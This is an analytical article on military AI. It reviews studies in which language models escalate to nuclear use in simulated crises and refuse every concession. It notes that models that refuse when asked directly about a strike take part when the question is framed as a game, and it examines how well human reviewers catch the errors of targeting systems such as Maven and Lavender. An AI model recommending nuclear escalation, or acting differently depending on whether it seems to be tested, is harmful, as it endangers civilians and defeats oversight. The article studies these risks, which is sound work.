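GPT-5.2's 14 per cent comes from two games, and in both the accident rule turned a lesser action into all-out war. Gemini chose all-out war once, by the fourth turn of a game.

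News reports used the 95 per cent figure for two different things. *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (King's College London, 2026) uses it for nuclear signalling, while *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* (Tom's Hardware) uses it for the 20 games out of 21 in which at least one side used a tactical weapon. The program introduced an accident in 86 per cent of games, but Jacobs, in *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, reports this figure as the share with unintended escalation and blames the models' choices.

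No model chose any of the eight options that involved making a concession, even when it was losing. The mildest action the models took was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9 per cent of choices. Nuclear threats seldom made an opponent back down. After a nuclear-level action, the other side reduced its level of escalation 25 per cent of the time.

Deadlines changed the results sharply. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against the other models and usually stopped short of using nuclear weapons. With a deadline, it crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use in every game and won six of eight. Claude won all six of its games without a deadline but only two of six with one. There were few games, and as Payne acknowledges, the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the scenarios may explain part of the change. But a model that passed a safety test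 without a deadline could still behave very differently with one.

The models' predictions were often good, but they tended to miss sudden changes in behaviour. In one game, Gemini expected a conventional attack on the last turn because GPT-5.2 had repeatedly threatened more than it carried out, but GPT-5.2 chose a large nuclear campaign. In another game, Gemini predicted GPT-5.2's decision fairly well. It forecast a nuclear threat, and GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning, which the simulation's accident rule then escalated to all-out war. Payne treats this game as a similar failure because the result was all-out war rather than the threat Gemini had forecast.

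### Asking the same question five times

Games are hard to repeat exactly, because one early move changes everything after it. Jensen and colleagues, from the Washington think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI, instead asked single questions with fixed answers. Two experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy. The researchers varied the country making the decision and, in some cases, the wording, then put each version to eight models five times. This produced about 380,000 responses. (Scale AI also builds planning software for the Pentagon, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.)

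In the 76 escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, or the threat or use of conventional or nuclear force. The share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear force ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended a threat rather than use. Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

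The models often gave different answers to the same prompt. A model's five answers all agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, and on 24 per cent they included both nuclear and non-nuclear recommendations. A headquarters that asked once would see a single confident recommendation and no sign that the next run might reverse it. Consistency doesn't guarantee restraint, since Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often.

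How often the models chose nuclear options depended more on which country was deciding than on wording added to the scenario. Averaged over all the models, nuclear options made up 31 per cent of answers when North Korea was deciding and about 10 per cent when the United States was. Jensen and colleagues don't call this difference bias, because real countries have different nuclear policies. Adding sentences that said the state's survival was at risk and a strategic nuclear strike was possible raised the rate significantly for three models, by 4 to 8 percentage points.

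A model's behaviour in one kind of decision poorly predicted its behaviour in another. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis, but it refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven. The two organisations' earlier benchmark covered foreign policy more widely. According to Drinkall, its 400 scenarios concern escalation, cooperation, alliances and humanitarian intervention. Jensen and colleagues report that models also differ widely on foreign-policy questions, and that their answers depend on which country is acting.

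The fixed answers left out responses an adviser might give, such as asking for more information. In a small follow-up, the researchers added "None of the above" and let the models propose something else. The models chose this option in 19 per cent of answers about escalation and in 14 of 24 answers about arms control. In all 14, they proposed cooperating if certain conditions were met. The original choices had therefore made some models look less cooperative than they were.

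### What do the simulations prove?

Some of the behaviour that researchers attribute to models comes from their instructions. Payne calls Gemini "The Madman" because it presented its unpredictability as a strategy. But the game's briefing described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, so a model playing that leader was partly following its role. The briefing can't explain everything, since each model played both leaders at least once, yet Gemini used unpredictability as a strategy on 29 per cent of turns, Claude on 14 per cent and GPT-5.2 on none.

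Models may also respond differently when a scenario is obviously a game. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) has two invented countries compete for a resource called "oranium". Several of the nine models refused to answer when researchers asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all of them took part when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game. A launch in such a game is therefore weak evidence of what a model would say in a real crisis, and a refusal in an ordinary conversation is weak evidence that it would refuse inside planning software, where the request may look like a routine exercise. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

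A language model has nothing to lose in a war, simulated or real, and Jacobs quotes Tong Zhao, a nuclear policy researcher at Princeton University, as suggesting that models may not understand "stakes" as people do. But human players also escalate in wargames, where they face no real danger. Drinkall cites a 2021 hypothesis by the scholar John Emery that abstract, computer-assisted games are more likely to end in escalation, including nuclear use, because they hide the human cost. If Emery is right, some of the models' aggression may come from the kind of game they were playing.

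The lack of human results in most of these studies is a serious gap. Payne notes that his models used nuclear weapons far more often than real leaders have, but officers playing the same game would be a fairer comparison. Neither Drinkall nor Jensen and colleagues have human results. Lamparth's study does, and it supports the claim that models are more aggressive than experts, but it covers only models from 2024 and one crisis.

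Some researchers find the simulations informative whether or not they can predict a war. Drinkall claims that models differ under identical conditions, so an armed force that chooses a model also chooses how much legal risk to accept. This holds even if all the strike rates are too high, provided that the models' ranking stays the same in other settings, which he has not tested. In *Shall we play a game?*, Payne (2026) says he wanted to learn why models act as well as what they do, and he has hundreds of thousands of words of their written reasoning to study. That text can suggest explanations, but a model's account of itself may not describe what produced its choice.

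Sensitivity to prompts can also be a finding in itself. Real staff officers write prompts too, and in a crisis their prompts may well mention a deadline or a threat to the country's survival. Zhao expects planners to have stronger reasons to rely on AI when time is very short, which is also when GPT-5.2 changed most.

Armed forces also want to use models in wargames, where a model's behaviour as a player directly affects the results. Thunderforge, a Pentagon project that Drinkall describes, aims to draft plans and test them in automated wargames. If the simulated enemy never makes concessions, as in Payne's games, a plan that would have persuaded a real enemy to negotiate will appear to fail. Payne argues that such simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against known patterns of human reasoning.

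League and Dawson (2026) argue in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that the cause of the escalation is unknown and worth investigating. In their wargame, AI players ran two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. Researchers could look for the cause by changing one feature at a time. If civilian strikes in Drinkall's game fell sharply when the menu had five strikes instead of 15, the menu would be part of the cause. If officers playing Payne's game also refused every concession, the rules would be a more likely explanation than something specific to the models.

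## Do human reviewers catch the system's errors?

A language model that recommends bombing a hospital does no harm if the officer who reads the recommendation refuses it. Armed forces that promise human approval of every strike rely on officers to refuse such recommendations. To do so, an officer must notice the error and be willing to overrule the software.

Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, describe a case in which review works. Software flags an unarmed person as a threat, and a human checks the video, sees no weapon and takes no action. That mistake is visible in the video, but an officer who reviews the label "command post" on the walled building sees the same antennas and night traffic that the software used, and may find nothing to object to. Wood and Rebera add that reviewers may not understand the system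 well enough to correct it, or may be too slow to step in.

One approval can also cover too many judgements. In *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, the International Committee of the Red Cross warns of a "rubber stamp" trap. Different people used to identify a target, estimate the harm and choose a weapon. If one program merges these steps into a single plan, the officer can only accept or refuse the whole plan, so the decision becomes whether to trust the program. The officer also cannot judge an option that the software dropped before displaying anything, a problem that Talbert (2026) describes in *The Triage Trap*.

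### Two opposite mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output despite available evidence that should lead a person to reject it. It can make people act on a wrong recommendation, or fail to act because no alarm sounded. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than the alternative.

People have died both when crews relied on a faulty system and when a crew rejected a correct one. In 2003, failures in the tracking and identification systems of Patriot air-defence missiles contributed to two accidents that killed three people. According to *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), the crews' established practice of defaulting to the automatic settings made the accidents more likely. In 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026)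 reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

A high approval rate therefore does not prove automation bias. An officer who approves 95 per cent of recommendations may be doing an excellent job if those are right and the rest are wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses "appropriate reliance" to mean the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference.

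Researchers measure how people respond to advice by asking for a first answer, giving advice that is secretly right or wrong, and then asking for a final answer. Suppose a participant correctly answers "school", the software's advice is "command post", and the participant changes to "command post". The advice caused the error, which is evidence of automation bias. If the participant had first answered "command post" and ignored the correct advice "school", this might be algorithm aversion or just confidence in the first answer. Giving other participants the same advice from a human analyst helps to distinguish these two explanations. Rounds in which the advice matches the first answer reveal little about automation bias or algorithm aversion, because the participant has no other answer to switch to.

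### Nine countries and a picture of an aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn used this design with 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or to an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with either 10 or 7 seconds for each aircraft. The later rounds hid more of the aircraft.

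The advice came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and was right or wrong at random. The researchers told participants either that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or that it was still in training. In some rounds, participants received no advice.

Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. Harder rounds raised the rate by 3 to 4 percentage points, and the description "extensive testing" raised it by about 2. People who had got every practice round right changed their answer after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, while those who had got none right did so more than 25 per cent of the time.

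The best-known result is that the chance of switching answers after AI advice varied with people's background in AI, a measure combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. The estimated chance was 20 per cent for people with the least background, 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

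The curve provides limited evidence about automation bias because it counts switches to both right and wrong advice. Its upper end is also based on few people, since three-quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### West Point cadets against the public

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They invited all 529 students on a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the task for a tiny amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

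The main test used only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the advice against a guide to wings and tails.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice answers that were right | 77% | 52% |
| Changed answer, all rounds with advice | 14% | 23% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, share of all easy AI rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, share of easy rounds where it was wrong (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
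| Did not switch to right AI advice, share of all easy AI rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The adjusted figures are more useful for judging a reviewer because they exclude rounds in which the AI was right. They also account for differences in practice scores, age, sex, background in AI, and attitudes towards it. On either measure, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

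Kahn and colleagues conclude that these future officers are better calibrated in their trust of AI, and one finding supports this well. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested as when told that it was still in training, and they cared little whether it was a person or a machine. The comparison group hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers. Cadets were also more enthusiastic than the public about AI's benefits, but less likely to believe that it is more accurate than people.

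The cadets' low rate of switching is weaker support. The advice was right only about half the time, so on a choice between two answers it was no more useful than a coin toss. A participant who ignored all of it would have shown no automation bias and lost no accuracy. The experiment can't show whether cadets would have made good use of an adviser that was usually right.

The figures for algorithm aversion are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues read them as a sign that both groups often reject correct advice. But 236 cadets had five easy rounds each, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, so about 524 easy rounds should have had advice. The analysis covers 516, nearly all of them, so it must include rounds in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. Roughly 258 of the rounds had correct advice, and the study counts 229 of these as aversion. Since cadets got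 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, in most of the 229 the cadet had probably already given the right answer and had no reason to switch.

The cause of the cadets' advantage is also uncertain. Kahn and colleagues suggest military training and West Point's teaching about AI, but acknowledge they cannot prove it. In their own statistical model, background in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice, which counts somewhat against the teaching explanation. Timing may also have contributed, since the public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common. The researchers reply that recognising a wing shape doesn't depend on knowing about technology. That is true, but people's willingness to believe a machine does depend on such knowledge.

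### Other military experiments

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published online in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July, reports two experiments that come closer to real targeting. The researchers built a close replica of an AI decision-support system used for military targeting and tested it with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

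Participants in one study approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from an AI decision-support system, especially if the strike would cause heavy civilian harm. More detailed information removed the gap. Yahli Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that they found no evidence of automation bias, but cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations. Shereshevsky also criticizes legal scholars for often assuming the bias without evidence.

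This is good evidence that soldiers do not automatically defer to a machine, but weaker evidence that they catch its errors, because someone who prefers human sources can reject correct recommendations as well as wrong ones. The extra detail made participants more willing to approve the system's strikes, which is an improvement only if those strikes were justified.

In 2024, Australian researchers measured 81 trainee officers' decisions to fire a simulated remote gun (Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*). Each officer watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, in which a stranger approached or walked past friendly soldiers. The stranger might be carrying a weapon, or only a camera or phone. Some clips had labels made to look like the output of image-recognition software, and some of those labels were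 wrong.

Whether the labels were right, wrong or missing made no statistically significant difference to how often the trainees decided correctly. The trainees seem to have relied on what they saw themselves. In one of the two series, they made more mistakes when the stranger held a camera instead of a rifle, shooting people who posed no threat. Correct labels could have prevented some of those shots. But the researchers had warned all 81 participants that the labels might be wrong, and an experiment that small could have missed a moderate effect.

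Surveys of more senior officers measure their attitudes toward AI, not how often they catch its errors. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, asked officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about their trust in AI for strategic decisions. His earlier commentary, *Trust but verify* (2024), reported that US service members doubted the merits of teaming up with machines in a war against a major power. Officers who express doubts in a survey may still approve recommendations without checking them after reviewing many in one night shift.

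None of these experiments lasted long enough to test that. They also contained far more errors than a working system should. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, a 2025 study of emergency medicine, made a quarter of the software's recommendations wrong, even though its designers wanted participants to keep trusting the software. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. Reviewers who have seen 300 correct labels in a row have little reason to expect the next to be wrong.

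### How many errors get through?

Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 5 per cent are wrong. A reviewer who catches 60 per cent of the 50 errors stops 30 and approves 20. The reviewer will also reject some sound recommendations. If they reject 10 per cent of the other 950, the force loses 95 sound recommendations, possibly including one to strike a command post that is shelling a town.

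The share of errors that reviewers catch depends on how much time they have. The rates below are invented, since nobody has published real ones for targeting, but they illustrate how the pace a headquarters sets could affect the number of errors missed.

| Time per recommendation | Reviewer hours for 1,000 | Assumed catch rate | Errors approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 167 | 80% | 10 |
| 3 minutes | 50 | 60% | 20 |
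| 1 minute | 17 | 30% | 35 |
| 20 seconds | 6 | 10% | 45 |

At 20 seconds each, every recommendation still has a human approval on record, and 45 of the 50 errors remain.

A more accurate system may not reduce the number of errors that get through if reviewers become less vigilant. If the error rate halves from 5 to 2.5 per cent, 1,000 cases will contain 25 errors instead of 50. But if mistakes become so rare that the reviewer's catch rate falls from 60 to 20 per cent, 20 errors will get through, the same number as before.

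The number of errors that get past reviewers also depends on how many targets the system generates. Shereshevsky contrasts a human process that might identify 100 legitimate targets in a year with an AI system that could generate 50 a day. If 5 per cent of those 50 were wrong and reviewers caught 60 per cent of the errors, one wrong target would get through every day. With the same rate of detection, the human process would let through four a year even if its error rate were twice as high. Catching every error would still not address Shereshevsky's main worry, that armed forces will attack many more lawful targets simply because they can now find them.

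A unit could estimate what share of the system's errors its reviewers catch by planting known errors among the recommendations in an exercise. The result would show how well reviewers find errors like the planted ones, but it would be a much poorer guide to whether they would catch an error caused by an informant's lie that nobody on the staff had anticipated.

### Remedies

*Show me the evidence* (2026) sorts the usual remedies into those that make people consider the evidence for themselves and those that help them understand how reliable the system is.

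Displaying uncertainty can show reviewers where to look. Suppose a calibrated system assigns 98 per cent confidence to 900 recommendations and 68 per cent to the other 100. Those 100 contain 32 of the 50 errors, so a reviewer with little time should start there. The cadets' response to the "extensive testing" label suggests that some users adjust to information about reliability. In that experiment, however, the label was unrelated to whether the advice was right, and the cadets followed it anyway. An overconfident system would likewise direct reviewers to the wrong recommendations.

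Evidence on whether explanations help is mixed. More detail made the Israeli participants more willing to use the system and, according to the study, made their evaluation more thoughtful. A 2025 review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI. It favours designs that make users check the output independently.

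One such design requires the officer to consider alternatives. The screen shows the evidence for and against a site being a command post, a school or a decoy, and the officer must either choose before seeing any recommendation or state what would prove the recommendation wrong. This should help with errors that are visible in the file. But the British analysts who worked through a matrix of competing hypotheses were hardly more accurate than their colleagues, so filling in a form about alternatives doesn't guarantee weighing them well.

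A simpler option is to delay the advice, so that the reviewer records a judgement before seeing the software's answer. Participants in the aircraft experiments did this, so reviewers may do worse than they did in ordinary practice, where the recommendation usually appears first. No experiment described here compared the two orders, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Delaying the advice also makes the review take longer, and people who have committed to an answer may stick to it even when the software is right.

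A second analyst can help a great deal if the two work independently. If each catches 60 per cent of errors, both miss 16 per cent, and the number of errors approved falls from 20 to 8. If the second analyst sees the first one's approval, or relies on the same misleading video, the number may stay close to 20. Adding a second analyst also doubles the hours and increases false refusals. When either analyst can stop a strike and each wrongly refuses 10 per cent of sound recommendations, together they refuse about 180 of them instead of 95. The ICRC recommends that users be able to check an output against another source of information, which directly addresses the problem of both analysts relying on the same video.

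The evidence for training is the most suggestive but also the least conclusive. The West Point results fit the idea that training works, but the two groups compared differ in many other ways. In the nine-country data, people with a little background in AI switched more often than people with almost none. If the same holds for soldiers, a one-hour introduction could make them more trusting without making them better at spotting errors. Warnings alone may make people too distrustful, as perhaps happened with the Australian trainees, who made no detectable use of correct labels.

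The other remedies depend on giving reviewers more time. The ICRC notes that armed forces already recognise "tactical patience", or slowing down an operation, as a way to reduce civilian casualties. But slowing down conflicts with the main reason for buying these systems, which is speed.

### When a commander's own judgement runs low

Wood and Rebera argue that people can responsibly use a system they can't see into if they have good character, practised judgement and enough knowledge of what the system does. They use "judgement" to mean the ability to see what a situation calls for when no rule settles it, and they treat it as a finite resource. A commander who has made hard decisions for 20 hours has less of it left. Letting software handle routine matters can therefore be a sound use of judgement, because it saves attention for the decisions that need it most.

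The earlier figures show how this could work. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 recommendations concern places near civilians, and 5 per cent of the recommendations in each group are wrong. Reviewers who spend three minutes on every recommendation approve 4 errors near civilians and 16 elsewhere. If they instead spend ten minutes on each recommendation near civilians and one minute on each of the others, they use slightly less time in total and approve 2 errors near civilians and 28 elsewhere. The total rises from 20 to 30, but many commanders would still consider this a better use of their staff.

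The sorting has to be right, however. If the software decides which places are near civilians, it may mistake a school for a command post and put it among the 800 cases that get one minute of review. Wood and Rebera's minimum knowledge requirement is also hard to meet here, because a user who doesn't know when an opaque system fails can't tell which cases are routine.

An exhausted commander is poorly placed to judge whether a tool deserves trust, so a staff should decide beforehand, while rested, which tasks the software may handle and when someone must check it. Software could reasonably plan a supply route, because a driver who meets a blocked road can report it and turn back. It is poorly suited to deciding whether a building is a lawful target, and the ICRC considers that relying solely on one system's output for this is unlikely to satisfy the law. A commander too tired to question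 the system's label for a building can hand the file to another officer or, if nobody is in immediate danger, leave the building alone until morning.

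## What happened when such systems were used in war?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, most of them children. US forces had used the Maven Smart System to prepare the day's targets, and people had reviewed those targets at several stages.

The other well-known case is Israel's use of two systems, Lavender and Gospel, in Gaza from October 2023. Most details of both cases come from anonymous sources, and the armed forces involved have denied or not confirmed important parts of these accounts.

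### How the school in Minab became a target

The most detailed account is a Bloomberg investigation, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). It relies on officials directly involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry, who described a series of small failures rather than one disastrous decision.

The school stood on land that had been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound, and US intelligence had classified the site as military years earlier. Commercial satellite images suggest that by 2017 the school was walled off from the base and had its own entrances. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

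Some US analysts noticed the changes. In 2019 one of them recorded the changes in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database that planners use for targeting. The main database kept the old label.

Planners may also have had poor images. According to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, Bloomberg cited a New York Times finding that targeting staff relied on images about seven years old that did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the commercial images, because an image from about 2019 should have shown the walls and the pitch. The military's image may have been older than reported or less clear, or nobody may have recognised what it showed.

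In late February the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air assault. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and The New Indian Express reports that staff had only days to assess and approve them. Preparing a list of proposed targets used to take hours, but with Maven much of that work took several minutes.

US Central Command (Centcom), which ran the operation, treated the Revolutionary Guard's navy as a high-priority target. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven with its old label, and it was among the targets recommended for the first day. Analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders traditionally check such a target before a launch. The New Indian Express reports that confidence in the label stayed high throughout. But if five reviewers approve a target because of the same database entry, their approval adds no evidence that the entry is correct.

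Specialists in civilian harm map the schools and homes around a target, among other work. Their reviews had become routine in recent years, though not compulsory, but none of them reviewed the Minab site. The Pentagon had cut their numbers by about 90 per cent, and Centcom's team had shrunk from ten people to one. The officials blamed both these cuts and a decision to keep the specialists out of planning. The officials could not say whether a review would have exposed the mistake.

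Some Centcom staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, and the officials did not know why. If the software wasn't checking for this, the lack of a warning was no evidence that the intelligence was current or consistent. Suppose one label in ten is out of date, and a working check would flag 80 per cent of the outdated labels and none of the others. A label that passed the check would have about a 2 per cent chance of being out of date. Without the check, a label would look the same on screen but have a 10 per cent chance of being out of date.

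The US and Israeli strikes began at 9.45 am local time, and the provincial governor said the school was hit an hour later, according to Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026). It was a Saturday, a school day in Iran.

According to the officials, the main problem was outdated data, and the failure came during verification. The US already had a written note of the changes, so someone could have caught the error without a better sensor, by connecting two databases or comparing the label with a recent picture. Planners then carried the mistake into their assessment of expected harm, since an estimate for a naval headquarters would not include children in classrooms.

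### Did Maven recommend the school?

Accounts differ on how much Maven contributed. Officials cited by Bloomberg said the site emerged as a recommended target after staff had entered it, so it is unclear whether software or a person recommended it. The Washington Post reported in March that Maven was generating and prioritising targets in the Iran campaign, according to The New Indian Express, but that claim covers the whole campaign and doesn't show what Maven did with this site. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Centcom, said AI helped staff process large amounts of data while humans made the final decisions on what to attack and when.

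These statements are compatible, because Maven could have ranked the school highly and a commander could still have approved it as a target. The available evidence doesn't support the claim that an AI chose to bomb a school, but human approval doesn't rule out that Maven played a part. If the software moved the site up the list, it also left less time for someone to question the label.

Palantir, which develops Maven, told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". It also said there was no evidence that its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data. They added that users of such tools often come to expect something different from what the contract specifies.

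Palantir's defence is reasonable if "fault" means a malfunction. Software that ranks targets by the labels in a database can work as designed and still recommend a school. The defence is less convincing as an account of the whole system, because users who rely on a safeguard that doesn't exist may check less themselves.

After the strike, Palantir added tools to Maven that recheck the underlying intelligence for anything that would disqualify a target. The tools have already caught some anomalies, according to a person familiar with the work. This suggests that such checks were technically possible, but not that they would have saved the school. A tool that searched only the main database would have missed the analyst's 2019 note. It would also help to know how many false alarms the tools raise, because staff who see hundreds of them may start to dismiss them.

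### What was Claude's role?

Anthropic's Claude ran inside Maven during the war, as Kane and Chaudhry reported, but even less is known about what it did there. It could have done anything from summarising reports to ranking targets.

Developments Today's *A Strike That Changed the Debate* claims that a layer built on Claude ranked and recommended targets, and that Maven generated hundreds of coordinates in the first 24 hours. This is weak evidence from a little-known website. The article also blames the strike on a database that returned the coordinates of the neighbouring Revolutionary Guard base, but United Nations investigators concluded that the missiles were aimed at the school building.

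The officials in Bloomberg's report spoke of the AI in Maven in general, so their criticism doesn't necessarily apply to Claude. If Claude summarised the Minab file, a faithful summary would have repeated the old label. A more useful summary would have mentioned the record's age, if the text Claude received included the date. Without the prompts and outputs, outsiders can't tell whether Claude repeated the mistake, missed a warning or never processed the file.

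### The inquiries

The US has not publicly accepted responsibility for the strike, but the evidence that its missiles hit the school is strong. A preliminary internal review reached that conclusion by early March, and some Pentagon staff had known within hours, according to officials cited by Bloomberg. Shalev (2026) writes in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* that only the US fired Tomahawks in this war, and that Cooper said on 19 May that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile.

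The number of deaths is less certain. Shalev reports that UN investigators counted 157 deaths, including 123 children. Iranian state media reported 168, and US lawmakers gave 175 in an October letter.

On 17 September, the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, a group of experts appointed by the UN Human Rights Council, reported reasonable grounds to believe that the US had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission ruled out that a stray missile hit the school or that an attack on the base next door damaged it by accident. The mission also found no evidence of military use of the school.

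The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that the mission concluded the US had acted on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, without adequately verifying it. The officials in Bloomberg's report instead pointed to an old label on a building. Both explanations could be true, because a report about a commander would seem more believable if the database already listed the building as his headquarters. Planners could have tested the label with a recent photograph, but they would have needed fresh evidence of the commander's movements to test the report about him.

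The mission also concluded that the US knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly. This is harder to reconcile with reports that reviewers were highly confident in the military label. Someone who never doubts a label may be careless without being aware of the risk, but planners who know their pictures are seven years old have a reason to doubt it. The Pentagon's records could show who knew the age of the pictures and who knew about the 2019 note.

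The White House called the Human Rights Council's work "unserious nonsense", and the State Department said it gave the report no credibility. As Gulf News reports them, neither response offers another explanation of the strike. Shalev writes that the mission had sent Washington three letters and got no reply. President Trump, who had earlier suggested that Iran was to blame, said in June that nobody had attacked the school on purpose. In July he doubted that anyone could ever say what had happened.

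The Pentagon's own findings remain secret. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* says CNN reported in July that the military had delayed an intelligence review of the strike. *Pentagon Yet to Launch Final Phase of Probe Into Deadly Strike* (2026), a summary of the same CNN report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, says the department had failed for months to start the final phase. Officials told Bloomberg in September that the full investigation had been nearly complete for several months. The CNN and Bloomberg reports may concern different work, since the military had also opened a separate investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike.

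By October, senior officials intended to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Officially, the investigation was still under way. On 22 November, after the elections, InfoCom reported that the Pentagon had still not said what caused the strike. The account of the old label, the unconnected note and the reliance on Maven therefore still depends on anonymous officials who had direct knowledge of the inquiry but chose what to disclose. Outsiders can't check what they left out.

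### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

The main evidence from Gaza is about a method used on thousands of people, not about a single strike. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published *'Lavender'* in the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call. Six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war told him how the army used its AI systems. Lavender marked people as suspected militants, and Gospel marked buildings.

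According to the officers, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. It had learned from data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Signs that raised a score included sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. At its peak, the system had marked about 37,000 people. The scores had no natural boundary between militants and civilians, so the number of targets depended on where the army set the threshold.

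About two weeks into the war, staff checked a random sample of several hundred marked people by hand and found that about 90 per cent belonged to an armed group. The officers said the army then let them use Lavender's lists without examining the raw intelligence behind each name. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

If the 10 per cent error rate held for all 37,000 people, about 3,700 of them were wrongly marked. The sample could support a rough estimate of this kind. If staff checked 300 people and found 30 errors, for example, the true rate would probably lie between 7 and 13 per cent. But the error rate depends on who counted as a militant. One source told Abraham that the training data had included civil defence workers. If the staff who checked the sample used an equally loose definition, the real error rate was higher.

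The reported review could not have corrected many of these errors. Twenty seconds for each of 37,000 people comes to about 206 hours, which a small team could finish in days. Checking that a target is male would catch a woman who had been given a man's phone, but would not distinguish a militant from his brother or from another man with the same name. The experiments on automation bias test whether people notice errors they could detect, whereas these officers seem to have been looking at information that seldom showed whether a target had been correctly identified.

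The Israeli military rejected much of this account. It said it does not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people eligible for attack. It also said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions.

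A program can combine intelligence sources in a database and also score people, so the disagreement over the word "database" matters less than it seems. Calling the program an information tool doesn't show how officers used it. The central dispute is whether analysts really carried out independent checks. The officers describe what they did, and the military cites its rules. Logs showing what the analysts opened, how long they spent and how often they refused a target could help settle this. Without them, six officers' consistent testimony is substantial evidence that rushed reviews took place, but weaker evidence of how common they were across the army.

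The military has been more open about Gospel. In November 2023 it said on its website that the system quickly and automatically extracts intelligence and recommends targets, which a person then compares with his or her own identification. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said Gospel had produced 100 targets a day during the 2021 war in Gaza, where the army had previously found about 50 a year. These figures show how fast Gospel produced targets but not how many of the targeted buildings were military objectives, and the press reports give no error rate for it like the one for Lavender.

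The Gaza case, as the officers described it, involved several kinds of uncertainty. The main one at the identification step was that the same phone records could have different explanations. A militant may change phones to avoid surveillance, but a civilian may do so because a phone broke, and people displaced by bombing also move often. More records of the same kind would not show which explanation was right, and the verification step added almost no evidence that could.

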